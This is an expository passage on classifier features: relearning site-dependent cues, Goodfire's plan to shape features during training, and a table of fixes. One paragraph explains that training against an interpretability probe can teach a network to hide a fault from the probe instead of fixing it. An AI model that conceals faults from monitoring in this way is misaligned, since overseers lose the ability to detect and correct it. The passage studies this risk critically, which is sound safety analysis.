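An unstable feature, whose link with the label can reverse from site to site, is still useful if the direction of the link at each site is known. Eastwood, Singh and colleagues (2023) showed in *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* how a network can learn that direction at a new site without any labels there. The method needs a stable feature, whose link with the label is the same everywhere. A classifier that uses only the stable feature gives the new examples provisional labels, and a second classifier learns from those labels how the unstable feature relates to the label at that site.

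The provisional labels contain errors, but the method can correct for them. Let $\hat Y$ be the provisional label, $Y$ the true one and $u$ the value of the unstable feature. If the provisional labels are right for a fraction $\epsilon_1$ of class 1 and $\epsilon_0$ of class 0, then

$$P(Y=1 \mid u) = \frac{P(\hat Y = 1 \mid u) + \epsilon_0 - 1}{\epsilon_0 + \epsilon_1 - 1} .$$

Suppose a classifier uses shape to sort handwritten digits into high and low, and is right 75 per cent of the time for each class. At a new site, it labels 30 per cent of the red digits high. The true share is then $(0.30 + 0.75 - 1)/0.5 = 0.10$, so 90 per cent of the red digits there are low. The shape classifier's output can therefore be used to find a cue that is more accurate than shape.

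The researchers ran a test of this kind, in which the link between colour and the correct answer was the reverse of that in training. Ordinary training was right 27.9 per cent of the time, and a method that tries to use only stable features was right 69.7 per cent of the time. The researchers' own method reached 88.1 per cent, close to the 89.9 per cent reached by a network trained with labels from the test site. On a collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, adapting to each new style raised accuracy by about 2 to 3 percentage points. On the tissue slides of the Camelyon collection, all the methods did about equally well.

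The correction assumes that, within each class, the stable feature's errors are independent of the unstable feature. If red ink also smudged the digits, the shape classifier would make more errors on red digits and the formula would give the wrong share. The method did well in one artificial test that violated this assumption, but nobody has yet worked out how large a violation it can tolerate. It also requires a stable classifier with accurate probabilities and a good number of examples from each new site, and it doesn't help with a feature that the designer has forbidden.

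For a context cue such as scanner type, though, this may be better than removal. The earlier calculation favoured using the cue only at familiar clinics, but a network that relearns it might also use it at new ones.

### Intentional design

Goodfire, the company that studied DNA fragments in Alzheimer's disease, wants to choose features while a network is learning them. *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, its 2026 statement of aims, gives the example of a model that trains on arithmetic written in the style of a pirate. The model gets better at arithmetic but also starts to talk like a pirate. The designer can compare the change that each text would make to the model with the directions of a sparse autoencoder. This comparison shows that the model would learn both things and, in principle, lets the designer keep only the arithmetic.

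Goodfire reports that the obvious method, deleting the pirate direction from each update, fails because the model learns the same thing in another way. The company says it has algorithms that avoid this problem, but gives no figures for them in its statement and describes its current techniques as suited to fairly simple behaviours.

Many researchers object to using interpretability tools in training at all. If training rewards a network whenever a probe fails to detect some fault, the network may learn to represent the fault in a form the probe misses instead of correcting it. The designer can then no longer use the probe to find the fault. This is the same mistake as using the test set to choose between networks, with the added problem that training pushes the network toward whatever the probe fails to detect.

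Goodfire accepts that simple versions have this problem. In its work on hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact), it ran the probe on a frozen copy of the model, so the model in training could affect the activations the probe read only through the text it wrote. The company says this method reduced hallucinations and kept working over billions of tokens (word pieces) of training, and that the probe could still detect hallucinations in the trained model.

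This evidence is encouraging, but it concerns one behaviour and comes from a company with an interest in the result. The network could still learn to write false statements that the copy doesn't recognise as false.

Goodfire also suggests training with tools that take little compute and testing with different, more thorough ones. This would help only if the two sets of tools miss different problems, and the company concedes that the most successful tools so far rely on the same assumption about how networks represent information. It calls all such solutions hypothetical until someone tests them extensively. The designer of a classifier has a simpler safeguard: testing it under changed conditions that played no part in training. The result doesn't depend on any interpretability tool.

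### From verdict to action

The table applies once the designer has written down the requirements and tested the network against them. Where several actions would work, it lists the one that usually takes the least work.

| Verdict | Circumstances | Action | Check afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overfitted | More data available | Add varied examples from the same source. | Same-source test on fresh examples |
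| Overfitted | No more data | Use a smaller or more restricted network. | Same-source test on fresh examples |
| Right for the wrong reasons | The cue holds in conditions that software can recognise | Restrict use to those conditions. | Track how many inputs fall outside them. |
| Right for the wrong reasons | Conflicting examples can be found or made | Change the data. | Accuracy on new conflicting examples |
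| Right for the wrong reasons | The cue and the label always occur together in training | Delete or penalise the cue, then retrain. | A small set of conflicting examples, with accuracy for each group |
| Right for the wrong reasons | The cue varies by site, and a stable feature exists | Keep both and relearn the cue at each site. | A small labelled sample from each site |
| Inferior but legitimate | A better feature would cost more than it is worth | Accept. | Test again when conditions change. |
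| Better than expected | Mistakes would do little harm | Accept, and study the feature. | Replication at other sites |
| Better than expected | Mistakes would do serious harm | Restrict use until a trial supports it. | Results of the trial |
| Any | The requirements forbid the feature | Remove it, even at a cost in accuracy. | Erasure test, and error rates for each group |
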